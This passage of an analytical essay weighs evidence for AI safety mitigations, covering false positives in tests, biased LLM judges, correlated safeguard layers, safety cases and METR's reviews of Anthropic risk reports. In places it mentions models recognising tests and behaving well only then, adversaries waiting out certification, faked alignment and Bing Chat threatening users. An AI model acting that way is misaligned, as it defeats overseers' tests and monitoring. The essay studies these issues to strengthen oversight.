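The test may be too easy to raise the prior much. Researchers published favorable results for 34 defenses against adversarial inputs and jailbreaks, but only two of the defenses held up in retests. Suppose a sound defense passes its designers' own test 95% of the time and an unsound one passes 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the defense is sound by about 1.2, which raises a 10% prior to 12%. A test can also be too easy because the model can distinguish it from real use and behaves well only during the test.

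The developer may have run many tests. If it tests five useless filters, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Testing one useless filter on five measures of harm has a similar effect if the developer counts a pass on any of them as success.

Many AI tests are also too small, and researchers often report them without statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics. It also compares eight prompts for a small model on random sets of 20 test items. The prompt with the highest score was an inferior one 43% of the time.

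AI judges are a less obvious source of false positives. Developers often have one model grade another's answers because people can't read thousands of them. They check the judge against a sample of human grades and, if the two mostly agree, treat its grades as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. In one case, the judge's agreement with humans was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually call this "almost perfect", yet the comparison gave a false positive about 37% of the time. With that false positive rate and 80% power, a pass raises a 10% prior only to 19%.

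Arawjo found the same problem in real data. Six AI judges graded 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Their average grades differed between topics with a *p*-value of 0.00019, which looks like overwhelming evidence. Trained human raters found no significant difference in the same essays (*p* = 0.47). The AI judges had graded one topic slightly too generously and another slightly too harshly. With hundreds of essays, even a small bias can produce a very low *p*-value.

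A similar bias could make a useless mitigation look effective. If a new training method makes answers shorter, and the judge tends to rate short answers as less harmful, the harm score will fall even if the answers are as dangerous as before. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judge and the model made the same mistakes. A company that grades its model with a related model may therefore miss dangerous answers because both models make the same mistake.

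A developer can correct for a biased judge without knowing what the bias is. People grade a random sample of the answers, ideally at least 30 in each group, and the developer uses the differences between their grades and the judge's to adjust the judge's average and widen its margin of error. In the essay example, this correction raised the *p*-value to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples, it produced a false finding in only 3.7% of them.

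More data alone can't fix a biased test. If a flaw lets 20% of useless filters pass, a pass can't raise a 10% prior above 36%, even if every useful filter passes. John Ioannidis included this kind of bias in the model behind *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, his article about medical research. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment with the same title, agreed that there are many false claims but called the argument partly circular, because the model assumes so much bias that no study could be convincing.

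This objection applies to AI tests too, since a skeptic can dismiss any result by assuming enough bias. It would be better to measure the false-positive rate. A developer could put 100 sham filters, which block requests at random, through its whole testing procedure and count how many pass. This wouldn't catch every flaw, but 20 passes would be strong evidence that the procedure often approves filters that don't work.

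### From whether it works to how much

So far, we have assumed that every filter is either useful or useless. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* uses a continuous range of effect sizes instead, which is more realistic. A developer usually wants to know how large an effect to expect, and a prior can help with that too.

The charity evaluator GiveWell explains the idea with beer ratings in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The website BeerAdvocate calculates a beer's rating as if it had ten extra reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66, so the site's average matters less as a beer gets more reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews gets about 3.97, and one with 100 gets 4.88.

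For a measured effect, the precision of the test plays the part of the number of reviews. If the true effects of past mitigations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, the best estimate is

measured effect × τ² ÷ (τ² + *s*²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and *s* is the standard error of the test. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. GiveWell used a version of the formula for charities and asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics.

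Suppose that the prior for a new filter's effect is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ of 5 percentage points. A test finds that the filter cuts harmful answers by 12 points, with a standard error of 5. The result is statistically significant, but the best estimate is only 6 points (12 × 5² ÷ (5² + 5²)). If the developer needs a cut of at least 10 points, the chance that the filter achieves it is about 13%. A test with four times as many prompts would halve the standard error. If it also found a cut of 12 points, the best estimate would be 9.6 points, and the chance of a cut of at least 10 would be about 43%.

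The estimate should shrink toward the average past effect, even if that average is not zero. The trial of Embedding Formative Assessment found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, which was not significant. Education programs in the earlier trials had an average effect of 0.04. If we assume that true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best estimate for this program is about 0.07. A school should therefore be more optimistic about this program than about an untested one, despite the null result.

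Researchers in a field with many past trials can use them to estimate how much to shrink a new result. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) used 23,747 medical trials and found that a result that barely reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. But the right correction depends on the reference class. For Phase III trials that compare a treatment with a placebo, *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) divides a barely significant estimate by only 1.15, based on 178 such trials. Treatments that reach Phase III have usually passed earlier tests, so a good result is less likely to be luck.

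For AI mitigations, the standard error often leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. With 10,000 prompts, it may be only half a point, so the formula would hardly shrink a 12-point effect. But those prompts may not resemble what real attackers send. If effects in use typically differ from effects in tests by 10 points in either direction, the developer should add 10² to *s*². The best estimate falls to 2.4 points, and testing another million prompts of the same kind would not raise it.

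### Rare large successes

The normal distribution makes very large effects almost impossible, so the formula shrinks large and small estimates by the same proportion. This is a mistake in fields where most ideas achieve little but a few achieve a great deal. The distribution of effects in such fields is called heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed.

At Microsoft's search engine Bing, for example, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to an analysis by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a company with ideas like these should shrink small and borderline results aggressively, because most of them are luck. It should shrink very large results much less, because they are more likely to come from a rare success than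 from an enormous chance error.

A made-up example shows how much the prior's shape matters. It compares two priors with nearly the same overall spread. In the normal prior, the true effects of filters have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In the heavy-tailed prior, 95% of filters come from a group with a standard deviation of 2 points and 5% from a group with a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the best estimate of the true effect, in percentage points.

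| Test result | Normal prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points, standard error 5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 40 points, standard error 5 | 20.0 | 37.6 |
| 40 points, standard error 20 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

With heavy tails, the developer should be more skeptical of the ordinary success and much less skeptical of the very large, precise one. The last row shows that a result isn't credible just because it is large. Kohavi and colleagues describe a web experiment that seemed to raise a page's success rate by 337%. Each group had about 80 visitors, with 12 successes in one group and 3 in the other. In tens of thousands of experiments, they had never seen an improvement nearly that large, and they calculated that the result was more likely to be false than true.

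The effects of AI mitigations probably have heavy tails too. Many defenses have proved nearly worthless, but Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 attacks. Chance can't explain a drop that large, but real attacks may not resemble those in the test, so independent testers should try new kinds of attack instead of repeating the old ones.

Heavy tails also affect how much evidence a developer should require. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that, for typical Bing experiments, a feature with no downside is worth releasing if its measured effect is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero, which is very weak evidence. If releasing it has a downside as large as the benefit of a 0.01% improvement, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, stricter than the usual 1.96. A filter that blocks honest users has such a downside, so a barely significant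 result may not justify it.

### Layers that fail together

If a developer uses three layers of mitigations that each fail 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 10% of the time a shared flaw defeats all three at once, for instance because all of them misread requests in a rare language. Each layer still fails 30% of the time in total, so it must fail in about 22% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then

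0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11

With a shared flaw, all the layers fail together 11% of the time, four times as often as independent layers would, even though a test of any single layer would give the same result in both cases. Adding two more layers with the same flaw would lower the rate only to just above 10%, whereas five independent layers would all fail about 0.2% of the time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise notes that even a small common cause can account for most joint failures in physical safety systems, and that engineers can reduce it by giving each barrier a different sensor, technology or power supply.

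In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven techniques for making AI models behave well to see how many weaknesses they share. They check each technique against seven conditions that could defeat it, such as a model learning early on to fake good behavior. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one are all fairly easy to add to current training. All five conditions that could defeat learning from human ratings could also defeat the other two. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it still gives a reason to prefer a new layer that fails in different circumstances over a slightly better version of an existing one.

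Experiments with software give more direct evidence of dependence. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

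Redundancy still helped a great deal. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a less encouraging study of 12 models, in which a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies'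 models had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2.

These figures describe wrong answers to exam questions rather than missed attacks, so they don't measure how dependent a particular set of safeguards is. A developer can measure that directly by sending the same 1,000 attacks to each layer separately and then to all the layers together. If each of three layers lets 300 through on its own and their failures are independent, about 27 attacks should get through all three. If 110 get through, the layers share a weakness. Even this test may overstate the protection, because real attackers will look for whatever defeats every layer at once.

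### When nobody knows the prior

One objection to all these calculations is that the prior is made up. A developer's claim that a filter has a 64% chance of working may sound scientific, but someone else could have started from a prior of 5% or 50%. GiveWell accepts that priors are hard to justify and notes that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site changed the weight it gave its average. It concludes that people should still use a prior, although they can rarely do so with an explicit calculation.

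A developer with a long record of tests can estimate the prior with less guesswork. Suppose that 14% of its filters have passed a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The expected pass rate would be 5% if none of the filters worked and 80% if all of them did, so the share that works is about (14 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 12%. Kohavi and colleagues report that Microsoft's system for running web experiments uses priors from past experiments in a similar way.

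Without such a record, the developer should report results for a range of priors. The table assumes 80% power.

| Prior | After a pass, 5% false positives | After a pass, 20% false positives | After a fail, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 17% | 1% |
| 10% | 64% | 31% | 2% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 87% | 63% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% | 17% |

A single number from this table would give false precision. The whole table shows how much of the conclusion comes from the test and how much from the prior. It also shows that the false-positive rate, which a developer can measure, can matter as much as the prior.

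The developer should also state the prior at which its decision would change. Suppose it will rely on a filter only if the chance that the filter works is at least 90%. If the filter passes one test with a 5% false positive rate, the prior must be at least 36%. With a 20% false positive rate, it must be at least 69%. Two colleagues whose priors are 10% and 30% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement after one test, because neither should rely on the filter yet. If the filter passes two independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, the required prior drops to about 3%, and both colleagues should accept the filter.

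## What does a low base rate mean for safety cases?

A developer's decision to release an AI model usually depends on several beliefs, for example that a filter works and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. A safety case puts these beliefs into one argument so that other people can check whether together they show that the system is safe.

A safety case has four parts. The *claim* is what the developer wants to show, such as that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The *argument* breaks the claim into premises that would together establish it. The *evidence* supports each premise, and might include test results or a security audit. The *doubts*, which engineers call defeaters, are reasons a premise might be false or the evidence misleading. The developer has to answer each doubt or admit that it remains.

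Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. Britain's nuclear licensing system, which followed a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, used an early form of them. The approach spread to offshore oil after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked whether oil companies followed detailed rules. The public inquiry recommended that each company explain to the regulator how it controlled the major hazards on its platforms, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, and the regulator can reject an unconvincing safety case without showing that the platform is dangerous.

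### One weak premise

Suppose that an AI company's claim about biological weapons needs three premises:

- Nobody can steal the model and run it without its safeguards (90% likely).
- The company has switched on its biology filter everywhere that people can use the model (90% likely).
- The filter, which is new and untested, stops determined novices (30% likely).

If the premises are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%. The total is low mainly because the untested filter has only a 30% chance of working. Raising both of the other premises to 99% would bring the total to only 29%. But if the filter passed a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, its probability would rise to 87% and the total to about 70%.

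The filter would still affect the result most if the premises were not independent. The chance that all three hold would be at most 30%, the probability of the weakest premise, and at least 10%, because the premises' chances of failure (10%, 10% and 70%) add up to 90%.

The argument has a 76% chance of failing, but disaster may not follow if it does. The model may know too little biology to be useful, or perhaps no novice will try. If the company is counting on either of these, it should include that assumption in the argument and provide evidence for it.

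The two 90% premises need checking too. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering would have made the second one false. Another premise that must have seemed safe was that Claude had no internet access in the exercises that led to the PyPI incident and three similar ones, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

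### How older safety cases went wrong

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. Because Nimrods had been flying for over 30 years, the people responsible for the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

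The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable, meaning that one or two aircraft might have a leak during the life of the whole fleet. The military's inquiry into the crash found that the fleet had about 40 leaks a year. Existing maintenance records contradicted the rating, but the authors had little reason to look for them if they already believed the answer. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make authors look for dangers.

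Greenwell and colleagues (2006) reviewed real safety arguments and found recurring fallacies. Some authors inferred that a hazard was absent because nobody had found evidence of it. Others left out important evidence, or concluded that a system was safe because each of its parts was. An AI company could easily make the same mistakes. It might assume a filter is unbreakable because nobody has broken it yet, or test each layer of protection separately when all of them share a weakness.

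It isn't clear how much safety cases help, even without these errors. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson pointed out in 2011 that there was surprisingly little evidence on whether they prevent accidents. A safety case is a plausible measure that few people have rigorously tested, so the prior probability that it works should be modest too.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a filter stops all *n* attacks in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, and lower for any higher failure rate. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 attacks without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The developer would need about 3 million attacks without a failure to lower it to 1 in a million.

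The rule also applies to people. None of the 183 outsiders who attacked the prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers found a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the share of such attackers who would succeed is 1.6%. This limit is more than five times the rate in the later public challenge, where 1 of 339 participants found one against a more lenient version.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem for safety-critical software in 1993. The target for the most critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also calculated that someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of surviving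 the next 1,000. Anyone who expects a million hours of safe operation after a test of that length must have expected about as much before the test began.

Aircraft engineers can justify such a strong prior, for example by pointing to simple designs and long experience with similar systems. AI developers mostly can't, because the theory behind their mitigations is young and similar measures have a poor record. A short test should therefore reassure an AI developer much less than it would an aircraft engineer.

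The rule of three also assumes that future attacks will be like the ones in the test. An attacker who finds a wording that always works will get through every time, even if the filter stopped all 3,000 of the developer's prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves more generally that no finite test can rule out an adversary who can leave a system alone until an evaluator certifies it and still interfere afterward, because the evaluator would see exactly the same behavior if the adversary did not exist.

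A longer test doesn't solve this. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above the expected one would take about 22,900 trials, compared with the 40 that were available. That many trials would give much better evidence about behavior during the test, but the adversary could wait until they ended. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test creates a similar problem without any outside attacker. To limit the harm, somebody has to keep monitoring after certification or restrict what the adversary can still do.

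### Arguments that need no mitigation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) favors safety cases because the same approach could work for both today's models and much more capable ones, according to its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*. That document introduces a 2024 paper by AISI and GovAI, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which distinguishes three kinds of argument: that the model can't do something dangerous at all (inability), that it can't do so given the existing safeguards (control), and that it could but will consistently behave well (trustworthiness).

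An inability argument doesn't depend on mitigations, so their low base rate of success doesn't weaken it. To make one for cyberattacks, a developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, turns them into test tasks, and shows that the model fails them. When AISI began its work on safety cases, it thought capability tests were enough for some of the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models were not capable enough to cause them.

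Even then, a failed task was weak evidence of inability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A safety case that relied on the 5% result would have underestimated what the same model could do.

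Developers of the most capable models can no longer plausibly argue that their models can't carry out cyberattacks, since Claude has broken into real companies' systems during tests. They need control or trustworthiness arguments instead, and these depend on filters, monitoring and alignment training. The base rate of success for mitigations therefore matters more to a safety case as models improve.

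### Stating confidence

A developer who claims that a model "does not pose unacceptable risk" hasn't said how sure they are. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to attach probabilities to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify, but the attempt helped improve the argument.

Another approach is to estimate the harm directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks expected in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success causes. An attack with several necessary steps succeeds only if every step does, so each uncertain step lowers its chance of success. If an attack needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack has a 17% chance. A mitigation that halves the chance of success at any one step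 also halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

Blocking one step helps less if the attacker has an alternative. If phishing and a software flaw each give an attacker an independent 40% chance of getting into a network, the attacker's overall chance is 64%. A perfect defense against phishing would lower this only to 40%.

The evidence that Anterola and colleagues use is strongest for the total harm from cybercrime and weakest for how much a company reduces harm by restricting who can use a model, so they had to choose illustrative values for that reduction. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold. Their formula is useful even where its result is unreliable, because it makes these gaps easy to see.

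Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mostly uses words rather than numbers to express confidence. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

The second claim is a backup for the first, so this argument is less fragile than the one about the biology filter. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the model is misaligned and the mitigations fail is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If the mitigations were worthless, it would be 1%. Doubts about the mitigations can therefore raise the estimate by a factor of 2.5 at most, while a mistake about the 1% could raise it much further.

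Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" conclusion with four narrower claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Models that recognize tests might mislead the company both in its assessment of the current model and in its experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

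### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has been publishing arguments of this kind since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models had limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found weaknesses in the reasoning and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests.

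By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the independent commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

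Anthropic's conclusion can be right even if its argument is weak, but how long it stays right depends on why it is right. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the model is capable of causing one (10% likely), the model is misaligned (1%) and the mitigations fail (40%). If these are independent, the risk is 0.04%. If the next model is 80% likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises eightfold to 0.32%. A company that relied on its model's limited capabilities would then need a new argument, even though its mitigations work as well as before.

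Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR reached another mixed conclusion in November, about the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

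### Who has to prove what?

People who agree on all this evidence can still disagree about how much a safety case may rely on an untested mitigation.

The strictest position is to give an untested mitigation no credit. The company may install it but must show that the system would be safe without it. Regulators treat new drugs roughly this way, and the rule gives developers a strong reason to run tests. It also seems reasonable in a field where only 2 of 34 published defenses held up when other researchers retested them.

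But nobody can fully test a safeguard against a very rare catastrophe, so even a very good one might never get any credit. A company with five sensible layers of protection would look no safer on paper than a company with none, so companies would have less reason to build them. Supporters of the strict rule can reply that a company shouldn't release a dangerous model if nobody can show that it's safe. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two imperfect ways of protecting a model already in use.

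A second option is discounted credit, where the company starts from the base rate for similar mitigations and adjusts its estimate as evidence comes in. This uses more of the available information than a rule that treats a 30% chance of success as zero.

The main danger of giving partial credit to untested mitigations is that several small credits can add up to more confidence than the evidence supports. If a developer has five untested mitigations and gives each a 30% chance of working, it can calculate an 83% chance that at least one works. This assumes that the five succeed or fail independently, and the developer may have no evidence for that. It could also choose a favorable reference class, or use the base rate for mitigations that have some effect when its safety case requires a sufficiently large effect. Partial credit is therefore much safer if someone other than the developer sets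 the rates.

The third position is to rely on expert judgment. People who know a system well can consider facts that no base rate includes, such as how a particular filter works and which attacks its designers have already tried. METR's best guess about Anthropic's models is an example.

Expert judgment is hard for others to check, and experts have often been poor at forecasting how well a measure will work. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Employees may know the models best, but they have a stake in the answer, as developers do when they evaluate their own measures.

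Outside experts have less of a stake, but their readers may still have to trust their judgment. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

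Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that opaque judgment is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same methods on their own models, and independent scientists could judge both the risk and the investigators. This would make expert judgment easier to check, but some evidence will stay secret for good reasons, for example because it would help an attacker.

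A company doesn't always have to choose between the three positions. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of misalignment, the risk is 1% if the mitigations get no credit, 0.9% if they get a base rate of 10%, and 0.4% if an expert's estimate of 60% is right. A company that would accept a risk of 2% can release the model under any of the three positions, and one that would accept only 0.1% can't release it under any of them. If the limit is 0.5%, the company can release the model only if it accepts the expert's estimate, so reviewers should concentrate on the evidence for that estimate.

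## What should developers do before a mitigation has been tested?

Developers should adopt most cheap measures without waiting for evidence that they work, even if only about one untested measure in ten has a useful effect. With odds that low, a company shouldn't rely on an untested filter, but it can still install one.

Waiting is risky because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act early on limited evidence and perhaps hold back a useful technology, or they can wait and intervene too late. Developers face much the same choice with each mitigation.

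### Evidence first?

During a debate over a California bill on advanced AI, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risks they address, because a law based on a poor understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. Marginal risk is a sensible test for mitigations too. Blocking one technique on Claude Fable 5 looks less valuable once we know that much weaker models could write the same exploit.

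*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much evidence can stop it from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the document in court.

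Some risks also show no sign until it is too late to prevent the harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, but by the rule of three, nine successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence can justify postponing *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. They think the same lack of evidence is a reason to adopt *process* rules, which govern how developers work and often produce information. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Their 15 proposals for AI include registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

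The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also call for more transparency and for monitoring after release. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 people who signed the earlier paper had ties to AI companies or other technology firms. These are good reasons to read such calls carefully, but they don't show that Bommasani and colleagues are wrong.

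Process rules are also untested mitigations. Nobody has shown that registering a model prevents harm, so the argument for registration is that it places little burden on developers and produces useful information. By the same reasoning, developers' own measures, such as logging, incident reports and outside tests, are worth adopting on weaker evidence than would be needed to justify a filter that turns away thousands of honest users.

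Developers can also get evidence without waiting for a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm.

### When a 10% chance is enough

Suppose that a filter costs $1 million a year, including the business the company loses when the filter blocks honest users. If it works, it will prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year. With a 10% chance of working, its expected benefit is $5 million, so the company should install it. In general, a measure is worth adopting if

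*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that it works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the cost, which the company pays either way. Here the company would break even at a 2% chance of success.

High costs can reverse this result. If the filter blocked so much legitimate research that it cost $10 million a year, a 10% chance would no longer be enough.

False confidence can also turn the filter's net gain into a net loss. Suppose the company feels safer with the filter and cuts back on monitoring. If the filter doesn't work, this adds $5 million of expected harm. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't work, so the expected loss is $4.5 million, which turns a net gain of $4 million into a net loss of $0.5 million. The company can avoid this by keeping its monitoring unchanged, and by making every release decision as if the filter did not exist until it has passed a good test.

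Building the filter may also keep engineers from building something more valuable. If they could instead build a measure that costs the same and has a 30% chance of preventing $30 million of harm, that measure would be worth a net $8 million. Choosing the filter would leave the company $4 million worse off than choosing the other measure, even though the filter is worth building on its own.

The economist Jeffrey Liebman, who wrote about failed "can't miss" programs for Vital City, suggests that nearly every trial of a social program should include an extra group whose members receive the program's cost in cash. A program that does better than nothing but worse than cash is not worth expanding. The equivalent for AI would be a third group that gets the simplest alternative for the same money, such as a linear probe or a few more human reviewers. Google DeepMind's researchers made a similar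 comparison when they tested sparse autoencoders, and it changed their priorities.

### Many attempts

With a 10% chance of success per attempt, seven independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^7 = 52%), and 22 give about 90%. Liebman argues that even 50 attempts can be worthwhile if the problem is important enough. At a 2% success rate, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

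This works only if the attempts differ from one another. Suppose 22 training methods all depend on the same theory of why models deceive people, and the theory has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each method has a 20% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none will work. Each method still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 50%, and adding more methods of the same kind would hardly raise it. If the developer based 11 methods on this theory and 11 on an unrelated one with the same odds, the chance would rise to about 70%.

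The developer also has to identify which measures work. If each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about two measures that work and one that doesn't will pass, on average, out of 22 tested. Retesting those three on new data takes little effort compared with the harm of relying on the wrong one.

Funders often cut off a program after a null result. Liebman would prefer that they consider reinvesting, so that the people who run the program can use the findings to improve it. The critic that interrupted failing agents is a good candidate for this. Nearly all of its harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, so its designers could make it wait until the third step and test it again. They should use new tasks, because a critic adjusted to fit the old tasks will perform better on them than it would on others. They should also decide beforehand how many revisions they will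 pay for, or they could keep funding a measure that never works.

Liebman observes that organizations are often reluctant to change programs that have earned the label "evidence-based". This reluctance would do more harm with an AI filter than with a tutoring program, because attackers will keep trying to get past the filter after its developer has stopped improving it.

### Trials on traffic and on training runs

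If a random half of a company's users get a new classifier and the rest keep the old one, nobody loses existing protection, which removes much of the ethical objection to a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomize people's access to AI, but it gives advice that also applies here, including keeping the model version fixed during the trial, watching for people in the control group who get the treatment anyway, and randomizing in units that don't affect one another.

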